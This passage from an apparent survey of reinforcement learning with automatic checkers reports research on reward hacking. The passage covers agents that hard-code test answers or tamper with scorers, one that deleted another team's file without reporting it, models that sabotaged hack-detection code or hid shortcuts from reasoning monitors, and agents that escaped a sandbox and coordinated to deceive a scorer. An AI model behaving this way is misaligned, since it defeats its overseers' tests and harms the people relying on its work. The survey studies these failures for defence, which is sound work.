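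Occasional use of an accurate checker can also help. Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker on every tenth training step and the faulty one on the rest. Errors that had made performance plateau then only delayed learning, but the collapse caused by "python" still occurred. Preventing the collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases, the models kept writing the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

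### Learning only from rejections

A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance with Qwen3-4B. On CodeContests, 20.7% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, and on TACO, another set of programming problems, 64.5% were. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad mathematics problems for errors, 95.8% of its rejections were right, but 46.3% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

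Their method, NOPO (November 2026), therefore makes rejected answers less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. Two safeguards keep it from pushing the model in arbitrary directions. First, the push on a rejected answer weakens as the answer's probability falls below what it was under a reference model. Second, NOPO multiplies each push by the fraction of answers in the group that passed. If two programs in eight pass, the six failures get a quarter of the full push, and if none pass, the group has no effect.

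Xu and colleagues trained on public tests and compared several methods on CodeContests. One of them, w-Reinforce, learns from both passing and failing solutions but gives the failing ones more weight.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| w-Reinforce | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

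NOPO did best with many samples, but GRPO was ten points ahead with one sample, despite the false positives in its reward. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, NOPO's single-sample accuracy was slightly below the base model's. But its advantage with many samples carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, NOPO solved 32.1% of CodeForces problems with 16 samples, compared with 24.6% for GRPO.

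Training on failures tends to keep samples varied, and much of NOPO's gain may come from this rather than from avoiding false positives. w-Reinforce still rewards accepted answers, including wrong ones, yet it achieved most of the same improvement at 512 samples. A user would also need a better checker than the public tests to pick a correct program from those samples.

Ignoring accepted answers does not fully protect against a learnable trigger either. Making rejected answers less likely moves probability to all other answers, including wrong ones that the checker never rejects. NOPO's safeguards change the size of the updates, but NOPO would still never penalize an answer that always passes because it contains "python". Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on incomplete checks, not on planted triggers of this kind.

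## When models satisfy the checker without doing the task

The sort-and-take-second program is a failed attempt at the task that passes because the tests are incomplete. A model could write it with no information about the tests. But a model could also write a program that recognizes the lists in the tests and returns a stored answer for each. An agent with access to the test files could change them so that every program passes. Storing answers and changing the tests are useful only for getting a pass. The checker accepts the program in all three cases, so training reinforces all three equally.

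Intentions are hard to observe, so evaluators often define cheating by the rules of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Other researchers use "reward hacking" more broadly, for any case where the model's work is rated better than it is.

### Building programs against visible tests

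*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, whose reference solution has about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, any number of times. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a complete program would pass both suites.

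The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The agents, which ran on models from late 2025 and early 2026, passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that nine runs in ten stay below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only roughly, since the fitted line has an R² of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to possible interactions between features, which multiply much faster than the tests of single features. Going from 10 features to 40 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 780.

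One agent, given the task of building a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table. Best-of-n selection would select the same program if it ranked programs by these tests.

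Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues count these failures as reward hacking, although they say the failures are not deliberate. But combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an agent that tried its best to do the whole task would also show a gap. The gap therefore measures how much the visible tests overrate a program, not how often agents cheat. Weaker models had larger gaps, which may reflect lower ability more than a greater tendency to cheat.

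### Showing the agent more tests

Zhao and colleagues then varied what the visible tests covered but kept the held-out tests the same. At the lowest level, each visible test checked a single feature. The next level added tests that combined features, and the highest added combinations about as hard as those in the held-out suite.

Adding combinations had mixed results. On one database task, it cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but that suite has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

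More tests help if the agent could have built the right design but had no reason to. The database agent could pass all the tests of individual features without making its parts work together. Once a visible test combined those features, the agent could see what was wrong and fixed it.

The parts of a compiler depend closely on one another, so a change that makes one test pass can make another fail. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent struggled to meet the conflicting demands of the larger suite. An agent that can't find a design that meets them all can still raise its visible score by writing special cases for individual tests. Those special cases don't help with the held-out tests and may make the program harder to correct, which would explain why the gap grew.

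Giving an agent more attempts did not reliably close the gap either. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, agents tried to speed up small pieces of GPU code. After ten steps, 26.4% of the tasks showed a speedup in the visible measurement but no speedup when the code ran as part of a full training workload. After 100 steps, that share rose to 57.8%.

### How often current models cheat

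The security company Gray Swan measures cheating directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results and details of the method. The table shows some of the models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
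|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, so the rates cover more than fooling a checker. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

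The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, though they clearly differ from the worst. The rates also depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose and don't show how often users will encounter cheating in ordinary work.

Other benchmarks suggest that training contributes to cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite one in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In another, cheating in 1% of the fine-tuning examples led to severe hacking once RLVR began. This is a particular concern for developers who use rejection-sampling fine-tuning before RLVR, because the filter keeps any cheat that passes the checker.

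### From cheating to wider misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn something more general. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied in a controlled setting how simple ways of gaming a task can develop into tampering with the reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's real training.

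The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about reward hacks, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments they knew to be vulnerable. As they expected, the model learned to hack, but its behavior also got worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about pretending to share its developers' goals. Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

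One remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still hacked almost every time it could, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a hack doesn't break the rules if the prompt permits it, so training reinforces hacking where it is allowed rather than a general willingness to break rules. Preventing the hacks also worked, as did more varied safety training.

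Models trained with inoculation prompting still cheat, so developers also have to repair the environments. The experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misconduct, but it made hacking unusually easy to learn, so it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. Faisal reports that Anthropic found a similar pattern in research published in August 2026.

### Models that try to please the grader

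A model can cheat without any idea of what is checking its work. For example, it might skip difficult tests out of habit because doing so used to earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader, such as a checker, reward model or monitor, rewards. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

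A reward-seeker may never cheat if it believes that the grader rewards honest work. To detect one, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

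grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

A model that always follows the grader gets 100 points, one that always follows the developer gets −100, and one that ignores both gets zero. The two preferences must conflict, because if the documents mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might write more comprehensions on the assumption that users liked them too.

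The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed close to zero when the documents set users against developers, or either group against a fictional law. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

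The same method also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what its documents said the grader rewarded. The early version's behavior depended on this much less. A good score on a safety test is therefore weak evidence that a reward-seeking model is safe, because the model may behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

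To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that another group had trained to reward hack. This version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But the rise during training may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the rise with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. The two models differ in many ways, including how they were built and trained, so the comparison does not show what causes reward-seeking.

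Varied training may be one cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose developers spread 10,000 samples evenly over ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 1,000 samples. With 1,000 environments, it can do so in only ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 samples either way. Egashira and colleagues' trigger words, which worked on every problem, likewise did more harm than the task-specific gaps in Zhang's tests. Varied training favors useful general skills for the same reason, so reducing variety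 is not an attractive remedy.

### Hiding the tests and isolating the grader

Hiding the tests keeps a model from storing their answers, but a program that happens to exploit a gap in them still earns the reward, so training makes such programs more common. To notice this, developers need separate tests that affect neither the rewards nor the choice of which version of the model to keep. Good tests are expensive to write, and developers have to replace these separate ones once they start tuning the model against them. Hidden tests also make honest work harder, because the agent can't see which test failed and fix the cause.

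Isolating the grader prevents the agent from changing the tests or the recorded score. The agent works in one sandbox, and a separate system that it cannot modify copies out the finished work, adds a clean set of tests and runs them elsewhere. The copied program can still contain stored answers, however, and isolation adds setup and computation to every sample. If the developers also cut off the network, the agent can't download software it may legitimately need.

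Sandboxes can also fail. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped from a supposedly offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

### Detecting cheats

Developers can have another language model read the record of a run and look for cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, of which 249 contained no cheating. The best detector, GPT-5.2, which is now an old model, scored 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it could compare several.

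These scores are averages of two F1 scores, one for cheating and one for honest work, not the share of cheats caught. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on the full set. Detectors had the most trouble with cheats they could recognize only by understanding the task's purpose.

Even a much better detector raises many false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose 1% of runs involve cheating, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of honest runs. Only about 15% of its flags would be correct. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but takes time. It warns that its detector may still have missed some cases, and UK AISI likewise treats its figures as lower bounds.

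*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This makes it possible to measure cheating reliably and to test whether warnings in the prompt reduce it, though the automatic detection covers only the planted loopholes.

Asking agents to check themselves has given inconsistent results. In the GPU experiment, Zhao and colleagues had the agent review its own work for signs of hacking each time its visible score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but the same procedure raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm design problems.

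Catching a cheat may also not stop it from spreading if other agents have already seen it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On new problems, with no teammates' work on view, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. Developers may therefore need to remove rejected cheats from shared records instead of just marking them.

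### Penalizing what the model writes

A model's written reasoning can reveal cheating that isn't visible in its final answer, as when o3 explained its choice of an even number. Penalizing such reasoning during training can teach the model to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

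Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Without the penalty, developers give up an easy way to discourage cheating that the model openly describes, but they can still read the reasoning to find the flaw in a task and fix it. Even then, the reasoning is an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

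## Tasks and qualities that no checker covers

Even a checker that no model can game may test only part of what a developer wants. A program that looks up customers by name can pass every test and still paste whatever the user types into a database query, which lets an attacker read or delete the data. Ordinary tests also don't measure readability, and a checker that compares only final answers doesn't evaluate the reasoning. Many tasks, such as choosing a research question, have no programmed checker.

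### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A model rewarded only for its final answer can write reasoning that has no bearing on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance (CIR) measures whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens and record p_k, the probability that the model then gives to the answer it chose after all T tokens. They compare p_k with the final probability, p_T, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two distributions are identical. CIR is the average over all the cut-off points:

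CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last step and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

Sufficiency (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. This test is lenient because reasoning can skip steps and still pass.

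In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 40 kinds of automatically scored puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18 kinds, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. They also ran the experiment on two other sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.2-3B.

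On many of these puzzles, the model didn't need to reason. Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer immediately. It did about as well as the copy that reasoned on puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, and was five points more accurate on average. Reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points where either measure was high.

On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero, fine-tuning before RLVR on 64 explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from under 0.1 to about 0.65. It also raised accuracy.

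Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same, without needing another model's explanations. A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the results with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained. But rewarding clear reasoning may carry some of the same risk as penalizing what a model writes, because a model could learn to write a tidy derivation that leaves out a shortcut. A CIR reward gives some protection, since text that the answer doesn't depend on earns little. All of these models were small and had no earlier training in long reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how much today's leading models rely on what they write.

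### From mathematics and code to unchecked work

There is little direct evidence that skills learned on checked tasks carry over to unchecked ones, as developers hope. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice medical questions and report that the gains carried over to open-ended ones, but this is transfer within one subject. The model that *DAPO* trained on mathematics did not improve even on Minerva's physics problems, which have checkable answers. Training with a faulty checker can also lower a model's performance on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which it cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

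Tests of finished models on work that calls for judgment give more evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the capability tests of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task was to design an evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

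In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. When they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

A rejected paper shows that agents are worse at open-ended research, but not that the gap is growing. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people often confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. On a benchmark where experts and models score the same conceptual arguments, Todd finds steady progress since 2023 and projects that models will match experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and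 GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less verifiable tasks but take longer.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a gap can widen while performance improves on both sides of it. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Todd's examples also come from work that someone has found a way to score, which may leave out the hardest cases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with company data on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides being harder to check.

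None of this isolates the effect of RLVR, because newer models also have better pretraining and more human feedback. A direct test would have people grade the same model's work on tasks that no checker covers, before and after RLVR.

### Alignment research with and without a score

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, includes measurable and unmeasurable work. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of each kind.

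In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The overall score was a geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

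The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

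For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents needed an average of six hours of trial and error to overtake the best researcher. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from feedback rather than better initial ideas.

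*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research proposals before anyone has carried them out. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a confident and clear preference. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

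The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, which is barely above chance with so few pairs. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the successful agents, did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions, like the human researchers', said not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

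TASTE measures agreement with experts, not which proposal would have led to better research. Before the discussions and filtering, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The two studies also used different tasks, so the lack of a score may not explain the whole difference.

Agents that do well only where there is a score could produce convincing safety research with errors in the parts nobody can measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

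### Rubrics

Where no programmed checker exists, developers need some other source of reward. One option is a rubric, which breaks a vague standard into specific criteria:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for each prompt. For an explanation of opportunity cost, one might be that the answer includes an example.
2. The policy writes several answers.
3. Another language model, the judge, marks which criteria each answer meets.
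4. The marks are combined into a reward, and an algorithm such as GRPO compares the answers.

The quality of the rubric affects what the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when the rubric writer had reference answers, and 32.0 when it did not.

In another medical experiment, a weak judge gave answers credit for criteria they had not met. The share of newly given credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such rise, but when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the policy had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out part of what makes an answer good.

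### Judges fooled by trivial text

Language-model judges can also compare an answer with a reference, which helps when correct answers take too many forms for an answer matcher. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, supplementing the matcher with a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. But in another study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while those at 92% or more improved it.

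Some judges accept answers with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that the average acceptance rate for such answers was 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, all of which are now old models. A policy can learn to produce these answers during training. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

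Researchers have fine-tuned judges to reject the texts that had fooled them. This cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42, but a new search found other texts that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Judges that reason before deciding may only hide the problem, because policies trained against them learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used to evaluate the results.

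### Scoring each step

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, so it can reward good steps in a failed attempt and penalize a lucky guess. Developers often multiply the step scores to get a single reward. Ten steps that score 0.95 each give a reward of 0.60, but if the model wrongly scores one of them 0.2, the reward falls to 0.13.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, compared three ways of training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K:

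| Source of reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher only | 71.1% | 92.3% |
| Step scores only | 31.2% | 92.0% |
| Answer matcher, with step scores if every sample fails | 72.1% | 92.3% |

Trained on step scores alone, the small model learned to write orderly, numbered solutions that scored well but were wrong. On a set of hard problems, its solutions had an average score of 0.51 under the process reward model used in training but 0.03 under a different one. The larger model's accuracy did not collapse, but the step scores did not improve it.

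The combined method uses step scores only where GRPO would otherwise learn nothing, so they never override the matcher. Its gains were modest on most benchmarks and largest on AMC, a set of competition problems, where the small model's score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

Pronesti and colleagues use step scores on every prompt but rank all the correct answers above all the wrong ones. They order the answers within each group by step score and space the advantages evenly from +2 to −2. On four medical benchmarks, this method averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO. Errors in the step scores can still make correct answers less likely. For example, if six of eight answers are correct and no scores tie, the two correct answers with the lowest step scores get negative advantages.

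### The probability of a reference answer

Another method needs a reference answer but no judge. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. If that probability is 0.6, an answer sampled at that point would match the reference 60% of the time, so the average reward is the same as with an exact-match checker.

Long references cause a problem because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.005. The RLPR variant averages the token probabilities instead. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, it scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based matcher and 69% for a model-based one.

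These rewards are still too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference. They also don't help with tasks that have no reference answer, such as judging research proposals.

### Majority vote and a little outside checking

Majority voting needs neither a reference answer nor a judge. The policy answers each question many times, and the samples that give the most common answer earn the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, though the model may have seen those problems in pretraining.

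At the start of training, the most common answer was correct on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. This is possible because wrong answers vary. If the most common answer to a question is wrong and appears in five of 100 samples, while the correct answer appears in three, then five samples wrongly earn a reward, three wrongly miss one, and the other 92 correctly earn none. But every rewarded sample is wrong, so training on this question still makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer.

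Such errors can build up over a long run, because each update makes the most common answer more common whether or not it is correct. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Overall accuracy can also hide the damage. Across three models in another study, training lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, although single-sample accuracy stayed flat or rose.

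A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this. One system requires a Lean proof of the majority answer. In one comparison, a model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a model trained with the true answers. Translating an answer into Lean can introduce errors, and the method works only for questions that have a formal statement.

Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random. A poor checker can still help if it only adjusts the vote. In one study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based checker accepted were correct. Giving those answers extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same checker to discard answers made results worse, probably because most of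 the answers it kept were wrong.
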